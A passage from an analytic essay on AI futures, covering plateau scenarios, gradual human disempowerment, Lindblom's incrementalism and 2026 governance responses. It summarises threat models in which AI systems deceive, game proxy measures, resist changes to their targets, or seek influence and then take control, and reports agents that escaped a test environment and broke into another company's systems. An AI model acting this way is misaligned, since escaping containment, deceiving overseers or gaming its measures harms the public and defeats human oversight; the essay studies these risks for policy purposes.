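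### If a plateau began in 2027

To make a plateau starting in 2027 believable, a writer would have to explain why AI stalls soon after some of its greatest successes. The best explanation is probably that developers run out of tasks whose results can be checked. AI could keep getting better at mathematics and some kinds of programming, but its skills would not carry over to managing a building project or settling a family dispute. The writer would also have to explain why AI that is so good at mathematics doesn't help researchers find a way around the problem.

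Several companies in the US and China are trying different methods, so a plateau in AI progress would last only if all of them failed. Data centres already under construction would keep adding computing power for a year or two after investors lost interest. Because companies test models before releasing them, the public might also see better models for some months after research had stalled.

Even if progress stalled, the effects of existing models would take many years to arrive. Suppose a plateau halves the highest share of the tax office's work that AI can ever do, from 60 percent to 30. AI would then do 1.7 percent of the work at the end of 2028 and about 26 percent in 2040, a fifteenfold increase. The office would close fewer branches than it would without the plateau, but it would have to reorganise nearly as much of its paperwork and hire fewer trainees for years.

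Adoption might slow for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. The Centre for Future Generations thinks many people underestimate how strongly society may resist the changes AI brings. A bust could also force surviving companies to raise prices that investors had been subsidising. Downloadable models would limit those increases, because a customer could run one on rented computers instead.

A plateau could even make some organisations adopt AI faster. At present, a hospital that spends two years testing a model may finish with a badly outdated one. If models stopped improving, it could redesign its wards around a tool whose faults the staff already knew.

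## Slow loss of human influence without a turning point

In the tax-office scenario, a newspaper exposed the wrongly frozen payments, the minister resigned and parliament changed the law. Several researchers expect such corrections to weaken as AI takes over more of a society's work. People would gradually lose the ability to change what their companies, governments and media do, even if AI spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict and no machine seized power.

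### Three early accounts

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), described one way this could happen in the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Some goals are much easier to measure than others. A political campaign can try a thousand ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Machine learning is very good at improving measurable results by trial and error, so it would do more for the campaign than for Bob's judgement.

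In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", companies, police forces and legislatures would use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or a low number of complaints. For a while this would help, and people would fix the measures that went wrong. But a police force can also reduce complaints by hiding its failures or intimidating the people who complain. As the systems became more complicated, people would need more AI to repair them, and that AI would also be pursuing stand-ins.

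Police forces have done something similar without AI. *Clarifying "What Failure Looks Like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. People eventually discovered the manipulation, partly because outsiders could find out how the department worked. That might be harder with a police force run by AI.

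*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, puts more weight on competition than Christiano's story, in which the trouble comes from bad measures. Companies buy an AI "management assistant", and those that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years nearly all its human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

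Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and in the last the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending is the same each time because competition to produce faster rewards whichever company automates further, so reforming one company would achieve little. But competition doesn't fully explain why companies would use up the oxygen their own shareholders need. For that, the story requires the companies' AI systems to have goals that differ from their owners', which Critch attributes to the way developers trained them.

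Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) make a more general point, not mainly about AI, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. Research on human extinction had concentrated on hazards with a clear origin and a direct way of killing people, such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war. But the harm a hazard does also depends on how fragile a society is (its vulnerability) and how much of it lies in the hazard's path (its exposure). A society can become fragile over decades without any apparent disaster, until a fairly modest shock ruins it. Liu and colleagues warn that working only on direct hazards could even increase this fragility. For instance, a government might guard against rogue AI by putting one agency in charge of every powerful system, and then be helpless if that agency failed.

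### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions have also had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, because they could not run without people's participation. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook.

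People supply most of the economy's work and demand. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. People usually have money to spend because an employer needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers or close human supervision will lose business to those that don't. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

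Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the absolute case, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming and entertainment might still be almost free.

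Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that badly damaged the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. That put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting belief could be. The limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for other models. Some of those models will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is only a partial example of a culture that no longer depends on people, because it did little damage and people did much of the spreading.

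States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep the army reasonably content. A government that got its money from taxing AI companies and its security from machines would have less to fear from its citizens. Oil states are a partial precedent, because governments that depend on oil revenue are often less accountable to the public. One exception is Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so a state's need for its citizens can't be the only thing that keeps it accountable.

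### How each loss makes the next more likely

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, government and culture can influence each other in ways that work against the public as well as for it. Voters might regulate an economy that stopped serving people, and a free press might expose a government that ignored the public. But the tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and popular attitudes.

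A remedy for one problem can also create a weakness elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone a basic income. That solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people now depend on the state for their living, while the state depends less on them for taxes. If the state later becomes corrupt or repressive, people have less power to resist it than they had as workers. Similarly, a state that controls AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation also gains control over what the public learns about the state.

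This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying. A minister who asks an AI for better advice, a company that automates its purchasing and a lonely person who prefers an AI companion may each be acting sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its instructions would not be enough to prevent it. They suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them could fall behind others.

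Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why employers and governments would need people less, but they don't show how much of people's present welfare depends on being needed. If it depends mostly on laws, habits and affection, the loss might be much smaller than they fear.

### Accumulating damage and missing resistance

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes over. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken a society until some event brings it down.

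*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's example of a "perfect storm". AI assistants manipulate people, attackers threaten computer networks and biosecurity, and surveillance erodes trust. Meanwhile, AI destabilises the economy and infringes people's rights. None of these would be fatal alone, but each makes the others harder to handle. For example, a country whose people no longer believe official announcements would cope badly with an attack on its power grid. This future ends in collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe need not.

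Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both accounts are too smooth, because they contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down, and they treat the public almost as onlookers. New technology has often led to organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include hunger strikers, people who deliberately corrupt training data, and trade unions.

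Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose income depends on AI companies might become "AI-loyalists", and people who had lost jobs or freedom might organise against them. Emotional attachment could create loyalists too. He cites a study in which young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. Countries would also diverge, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could each slow or redirect AI's spread. These differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

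He also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden political upheaval caused by people expecting AI to transform everything, whether or not it has yet. If many people believed a prediction of human disempowerment, they might then resist and prevent that outcome.

Jedlička is right that these accounts say little about conflict, but some do include resistance, so the disagreement is over whether it would work. Christiano expects popular campaigns for reform and thinks some states may "really put on the brakes" but then fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, regulators demand detailed reports and citizens ask governments to shut the production web down, but governments can't do so without a civil war.

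Resistance to new technology has had mixed results. The Luddites lost, but Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. The studios still needed writers, however. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's power comes from, strikes will get weaker just as more workers have reason to hold them. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

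### A toy model of erosion and correction

A toy model, invented here for illustration and not taken from any of these papers, shows why this disagreement matters so much. Let *h* be human influence, the share of important decisions that people could still change if they wanted to. It runs from 0 to 1 and changes each year at the rate

(1 − *h*)(*c* − *ah*).

Multiplying this out gives *c*(1 − *h*) − *ah*(1 − *h*). The term with *a* represents erosion. It starts slowly, speeds up as people lose influence because each loss helps cause others, and slows when they have little left to lose. The term with *c* represents correction, which includes protest, new laws and the gradual repair of mistakes that Lindblom had in mind. It grows as people lose influence, on the assumption that bigger losses provoke more resistance.

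Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and that people start with 95 percent of their influence.

| Years from the start | No correction (*c* = 0) | Weak correction (*c* = 0.1) | Strong correction (*c* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 26% | 77% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Eventually | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Without correction, influence falls to zero. If correction is weaker than erosion, influence settles at *c*/*a*, which is a half in this example. The outcome would then be mixed, with people controlling some things and not others. If *c* is at least as large as *a*, people recover all their influence. In these terms, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh set *c* at or near zero.

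Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people need influence to correct anything. Multiplying the correction term by *h* represents this and makes the yearly change *h*(1 − *h*)(*c* − *a*). The mixed outcome then disappears, because influence falls towards zero whenever *c* is smaller than *a* and recovers whenever *c* is larger. With *c* at 0.1, people would have 87 percent of their influence left after ten years, almost the same as the 88 percent in the table. After 60 years they would have 4 percent, compared with 51 percent if correction did not depend on *h*. So a lasting mixed outcome requires some way of resisting that still works after people have lost much of their power, such as courts that AI companies can't ignore.

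### Why people might fail to reverse course

The post *Critiquing "What Failure Looks Like"* asked why anyone should find Christiano's first story likely enough to worry about. People usually try to fix systems that harm them, and Christiano said fairly little about why those efforts would fail, but Clarke offers five reasons.

- Companies and governments that give up AI lose out to rivals, so each waits for the others.
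- People who profit from AI lobby against restrictions.
- It is unclear whether anything is wrong, because income, health and reported happiness may all be improving.
- People forget how to do the work themselves, so turning the systems off would cause chaos.
- AI systems may resist changes that would lower the numbers they are meant to raise.

Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. Trade also made many Māori richer at first. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 they had a great deal of control over New Zealand's future.

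The comparison shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a disastrous loss of power. It also suggests that such a loss may not stay peaceful, since the British turned to force once they were strong enough.

### Would a sudden takeover come first?

Some people who take gradual disempowerment seriously think a sudden catastrophe may come first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to make powerful AI do what they want and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they fail, something terrible may happen before AI has spread through the economy. They reach the second phase, in which obedient AI gradually makes them irrelevant, only if they succeed in the first, and Mowshowitz would count reaching it as the good scenario.

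That is a reason to work on sudden dangers first, but not to ignore gradual ones, because some choices in the first phase may be impossible to undo. For example, if a government lets anyone download a very powerful model, it can't get every copy back.

The slow and sudden dangers may also be stages of one process. In the second part of *What Failure Looks Like*, AI systems that seek influence behave well for years because being useful is the best way to gain it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes many automated systems to fail together, and people can't regain control. Gradual dependence makes this sudden ending possible, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly doesn't rule it out.

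A gradual loss of influence can still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He thought the last people would probably die in the 2040s. That would be gradual compared with an overnight takeover but very fast compared with the spread of electricity.

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked when humans were ever in control. He thinks AI systems in different countries and companies are more likely to check one another than to unite against people. Mowshowitz replies that human choices could shape the world without anyone controlling all of it. Even if AI systems didn't cooperate against people, competition could push every owner to let AI act without waiting for approval, until the owners were only nominally in charge. AI systems checking one another would protect people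 only if some of those systems still served people.

### Could people live well without much power?

Losing influence might not ruin people's lives. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many rich countries they live fairly comfortably. If people kept their property and a share of the wealth AI produced, they might be in a similar position. The English landed aristocracy lost much of its power during the Industrial Revolution, but many of its members remained rich.

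Clarke points out that Christiano's first story could end in very different ways. People might slowly die out, as insects do when humans take over their habitat. They might be healthy but spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds. Or they might live better than people do now but have only a small say in the long-term future, which is roughly what Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind. That last ending is mixed, and its main drawback is how much people would never get to choose. Even Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment in culture would not obviously be bad in itself.

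People without power can't make a good arrangement last. Pensioners vote, and the judges, police officers and younger workers they rely on expect to grow old themselves. The industrialists who displaced the aristocrats still needed food, clean air and a country fit to live in. An economy run largely by AI might need none of those things. People could live well in it for a long time if the laws protecting them held, but if those laws changed, they might have no way to change them back.

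### Warning signs when no event marks the loss

Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, which also makes this future hard to tell as a story. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

Mowshowitz distinguishes human extinction from the earlier point after which humanity has no realistic way to recover. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who put irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. On those estimates, people could spend a decade or more going to work and raising children after the outcome was settled.

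Clarke worries that if change is very fast, the first clear warning may be the disaster itself. If change is very slow, warnings may never appear, or people may get used to them, as many did with climate change. Christiano adds that dealing well with small failures could prevent the medium-sized ones that might have alarmed people.

Since no single event may serve as an alarm, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several measures over time:

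- the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI
- the share of major company decisions that AI makes
- how much money AI systems spend without supervision
- how much popular media people still create
- how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

Some familiar statistics would be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe. Figures for crime, health or satisfaction could be actively misleading if AI systems were working to improve the figures rather than the conditions they measure.

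Measuring how much influence people have left may not be enough either. In the toy model, a society heading for a tolerable compromise and one heading for almost total loss differ by about one percentage point after ten years. Testing whether people can still reverse a decision would be more useful. A tax office could turn off its AI for a week each year and see whether the staff can do the work. Researchers could also count how often a ban on a profitable AI system ends its use, or how often a new government manages to change a policy that large AI companies support. A steady fall in these success rates would be a warning even if the economy were booming. The counts should include decisions that mean large losses for somebody powerful, because companies can easily give way when they have little to lose.

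## Muddling through as a model of how institutions respond

In 1959 the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom published *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, still the best-known defence of governing by small corrections. If Lindblom was right, institutions could cope fairly well with AI even though nobody has a master plan for it. In the toy model of erosion and correction, his arguments are reasons to expect strong correction.

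### The root and the branch

Lindblom contrasted two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, an official starts from fundamentals every time, ranking all the values at stake, listing every possible policy, using theory to predict what each would do, and picking the best. In the "branch" method, which Lindblom also called successive limited comparisons, the official starts from the policy already in force, compares it with a few slightly different alternatives, and studies only the differences.

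Suppose a city wants less juvenile delinquency. With the root method, officials would need to know how schools, housing, jobs, race relations and policing affect young people's behaviour, and nobody knows that. But they could choose between two court procedures by looking at what happened after similar past changes.

Lindblom thought the root method was impossible for complex problems, although textbooks recommended something like it. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, uses the example of the American federal budget, a 2,000-page document with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. No person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full review requires, so officials who attempt one leave things out by accident, while those using the branch method do so deliberately.

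People also find it hard to rank their values in the abstract. Few can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they see two actual policies. With the branch method, they choose the policy and the balance of values together. Politicians can even agree on a sales tax while wanting it for different reasons.

In the *Succession of Comparisons* section of his 1959 paper, Lindblom described policy as "made and re-made endlessly". Sensible policymakers expect each step to achieve only part of its aim and to have some unwelcome effects. Small steps limit the damage because policymakers can roughly predict the results from similar past steps, and don't have to predict the results of a large change. They can also use each new step to test the predictions behind the last one, and can often undo a mistake quickly.

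Lindblom argued that when policymakers ignore the side effects of a policy, other people will attend to them. Under the heading *Relevance as Well as Realism* in his 1959 paper, he claimed that in a society like the United States, where people can freely organise, almost every interest has a "watchdog". Farm groups, unions, school boards and tax authorities each react to what the others do, and together they produce a policy on the distribution of income that none of them designed. Lindblom called this process mutual adjustment.

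In an example from the 1961 paper, a president proposes a large road-building programme for defence, traffic and economic growth, and ignores nearly everything else. In Congress, the states and the owners of toll roads demand changes. Years later, churches notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back, perhaps without connecting the problem to the roads.

Lindblom knew that a watchdog for an interest could be too weak or arrive too late. By *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he was more worried about this and thought business had far more influence than other interests. Companies that sell AI can afford good lobbyists, while people who would have become tax clerks in 2034 don't yet know they have a reason to lobby.

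He thought change could be fast even when each step was small. A budget that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, and a quick series of modest laws can change a country more than one major reform every generation. In his view, American policy got stuck mostly because so many people could veto even a small change.

### What the critics added

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 with *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* He thought small changes were good enough only if existing policy was fairly satisfactory, the problems stayed much the same, and the means of dealing with them did too. AI puts the last two conditions in doubt. A health regulator's experience with last year's diagnostic software may be a poor guide to an AI that can prescribe.

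Dror (1969), in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, also argued that an improvement has to reach a critical threshold before it affects the system as a whole. Below that threshold, the other parts may adjust and cancel it out. The approval rule in the tax-office scenario had this problem until parliament limited how many decisions an official could handle in a day.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected that a series of small decisions usually follows from a large one, such as the decision to go to war or to start a space programme. Someone who studies only the small decisions will miss the large one that set their direction. In 1967 he proposed "mixed scanning", in which policymakers regularly take a broad, rough look at everything and then examine a few areas closely. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, he conceded that small steps might suit democracies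 in most circumstances but thought it foolish to respond to a hurricane with them. He pointed out that at the start of the Korean War, the United States had to double defence spending as a share of national output within a year.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed that such jumps are a regular part of politics. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they traced how American policy on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects stayed stable for long periods and then changed in bursts. They called this "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. Later work on public budgets found the same pattern. Most yearly changes were tiny, but very large ones were much more common than in a normal distribution.

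Their explanation is that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. While nobody else is paying attention, a small group of officials, companies and specialists runs each field much the same way each year. Evidence of problems builds up with little effect. Then an accident or a scandal attracts newcomers who see the subject differently, and policy changes a lot at once. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* likewise notes that crises or mass public arousal can produce the major departures that Lindblom thought extremely rare.

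A realistic future of muddling through would have long dull stretches and some frantic months. A government that has ignored a problem for years may also overcorrect when it finally acts.

Scholars still argue over how much of Lindblom's theory survives. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that he published several versions, which are not fully consistent. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that hardly anyone now uses the branch method as a complete strategy, but that its main parts are widely used in many applied fields, often alongside the formal optimisation that Lindblom distrusted.

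### When small corrections work

Together, these arguments suggest that muddling through works only when errors are small and reversible, news of them arrives before the next large step, and someone who hears the news has both the power and some reason to act on it.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), who had both worked for Lindblom, examined how well trial and error worked for technologies where these conditions looked doubtful, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They began by assuming that the United States had managed the risks badly and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process. Their history of pesticides illustrates each condition.

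Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists put a net around a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and fruit growers quickly complied. The harm was local and quick to test, and the growers wanted to change because they needed the bees.

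Persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and by then DDT was in wildlife and in people's bodies. By contrast, American officials knew about arsenic on fruit for years, but the farm lobby was strong and they could not make growers care. Boston seized contaminated apples in 1919, and federal officials spent a decade trying to educate growers. Exporters acted only after Britain threatened to ban American fruit in the mid-1920s.

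The delay matters more when use is growing. Suppose 10,000 people use an AI service that seriously harms one user in a thousand each month, and the number of users doubles every three months. If the company finds the fault after a month, about 10 people have been harmed. If it takes a year, the service has 160,000 users by then and is harming 160 of them a month.

Regulators of new technology also face a difficult choice about when to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension between knowing enough about a risk to choose a response and still being able to carry it out. A technology is easy to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it, but by the time its faults are obvious, too many people depend on it. The article finds that risk management has gone better where people understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. That understanding is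 poor for AI. At a September 2026 panel reported in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, three Stanford researchers described AI's abilities as advancing faster than the science needed to understand them.

### Corrections inside one state and one company

Utah has come closest to Lindblom's method. In October 2026 it began a trial in which Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). No accident prompted the trial. Utah had passed a law about two and a half years earlier, in 2024, that lets officials relax rules temporarily for AI trials. It had also already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines.

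The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The trial meets all three conditions because errors are likely to be small, a doctor looks for them before the next step, and the state can end the trial.

It would be less reassuring for stronger drugs. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there would be an 82 percent chance (0.998 to the power of 100) that none of the first 100 patients would experience one, and a 37 percent chance that none of the first 500 would. That is probably fine for acne cream, since a patient with a rash can stop using it. But a state that copied the same numbers for heart medicine would be loosening its checks on very little evidence.

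In 2026, OpenAI made corrections after incidents. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

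*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what it changed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. A model must also be reviewed before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

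OpenAI made these changes within about four months, but the September incident came only a month after the August pause began, so the first round of corrections was not enough. A system that can halt a model in 35 seconds also helps only if somebody notices a reason to halt it. Rob Reich, a political scientist on the Stanford panel, was more worried by the agents' apparently deliberate deception than by how well they had coordinated. Lindblom could assume that a road or a sales tax would not hide its effects from the people checking on it. If AI systems try to hide theirs, reports of errors may be wrong as well as late.

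OpenAI also judged its own conduct. California tried to change that by suing the company on 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit had changed no rules by early December. It may still encourage better safeguards, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one, and other AI companies will be following the case. This is roughly what Lindblom meant by mutual adjustment.

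### Corrections that need many people to agree

Congress has been slower. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

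No single incident accounts for all three, though a year of incidents has presumably helped. They differ modestly from one another, as Lindblom would expect, but any of them would be a big step from the present because no such regulator exists. That makes them harder to pass and to predict.

California went the other way. Its governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one exactly a year later. Under the 2025 law, large developers have to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that will miss a growing number of capable systems as training methods improve. But a state department has to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. This yearly review makes the law a good example of the branch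 method, provided the legislature acts on the advice.

International agreement has produced the least. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. General alarm about AI safety seems to have prompted the call, since its text covers serious incidents of any kind. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the alerts work, people would learn of errors sooner, but the alerts would not give anyone the power to act on that news.

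AI-assisted cyberattacks show that power can also be too widely spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in late November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The FBI warned in December about campaigns under way since at least October. The warnings came two or three months after the attacks increased, which is fast for a government.

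The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and thought that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. But thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms each have to put that security in place, and many have nobody whose job it is. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour depends on reaching these organisations.

Responding quickly also has risks. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), describes organisations racing to repair software flaws that AI has found, and notes that rushed repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed a rushed repair for an outage at the National Security Agency in November. Lindblom's method needs time after each step to see what it did, and an organisation that installs repairs every day may have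 to skip that check.

### Comparing the clocks

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same capability becomes 13^(*m*/12) times cheaper over *m* months. The table applies this rate to several kinds of institutional response.

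| Response | Time taken | Fall in the cost of a given capability over that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 11 days | 1.1-fold |
| From the July break-in to California's lawsuit | About 4 months | 2.4-fold |
| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act, counted from its passage | 18 months | 47-fold |
| Authors' suit against Anthropic over pirated books, from filing to final settlement | 23 months | About 140-fold |
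| A typical international technical standard | About 3 years | About 2,200-fold |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | About 4,200-fold |

The later rows are accurate only if the rate holds for years, and it may not. The EU's law also mostly predates this trend, so its row shows what a delay of that length would mean now.

Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack costs $10,000 in AI work today. At this rate, a 13-fold drop each year, it would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. A government relying on the price to keep most criminals from using the attack would lose that protection well before it could write a standard. The whole crime would not become 13 times cheaper, because criminals have other costs, such as moving stolen money without getting caught. A benchmark score is also only a rough measure of the ability to do harm.

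Some rules go out of date more slowly. A duty to report serious accidents within 15 days makes as much sense for a model that costs a cent to run as for one that costs a dollar, and so does making a company pay for the damage it causes. Rules that name a price, a size or a particular technique age fastest, along with rules that assume only a few companies can build a given system. The comparison is therefore a better argument for writing laws about duties and results, and for letting regulators adjust details without a new vote, than for thinking that law is hopeless.

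### Has patching held?

Supporters of trial and error can point to a good record. Morone and Woodhouse found that, despite dire warnings, none of the technologies they studied had caused a catastrophe in the United States. They counted the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a financial disaster, with nearby residents receiving, on average, less than 1 percent of a year's normal background radiation. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that a society that forbids anything that might go wrong stops learning and becomes less able to handle the dangers it failed to foresee.

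Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view about AI, and events in 2026 partly support it. That year's incidents led to pauses, new rules, a lawsuit and better defences, and society carried on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposing view in a 2002 essay on existential risks, which are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that trial and error cannot work for these risks because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to superintelligence and think people would have to get it right the first time. Someone can hold this view and still agree that every correction so far has worked.

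The absence of an irreversible AI catastrophe so far doesn't settle the matter. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 2 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one for all four years would still have been 92 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would have been 66 percent. The record is some evidence against very high risks from the systems of those years, and much weaker evidence about more capable systems.

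Kulveit and colleagues would add that patching could fail without any single fatal error if people gradually lost the power to insist on repairs. Nothing in the 2026 cases shows that this has happened. The companies and governments involved could still stop a model, end a trial or go to court, although Congress had not yet shown that it could pass a law.

Morone and Woodhouse did not think trial and error was enough by itself. The safer approaches they found also limited the damage in advance, assumed the worst where the danger was unclear, tested before use and dealt with the most serious risks first. In the 1970s, for instance, biologists who feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories worked under strict containment rules, and regulators relaxed the rules as thousands of experiments caused no harm. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*,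 also used Lindblom's own logic to identify four conditions in which muddling through becomes less useful and central planning makes more sense.

That suggests sorting AI decisions by whether anyone could undo them. Utah can quickly cancel its acne trial, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, so most of the checking has to come before the release.

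## The view that a middle outcome cannot last

Some forecasters think there will soon be too little time for trial and error. They accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow institutions but still expect an extreme outcome. In their view, long undramatic futures are rarely written about because they are unlikely, or because the undramatic period would be short.

### Four steps to an extreme

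The AI Futures Project has developed this view most fully. Its argument has four main steps, and opponents get off at different ones.

1. AI comes to do AI research. Models start by writing the code and later also decide which experiments to run. LeCun and others who expect a plateau get off here.
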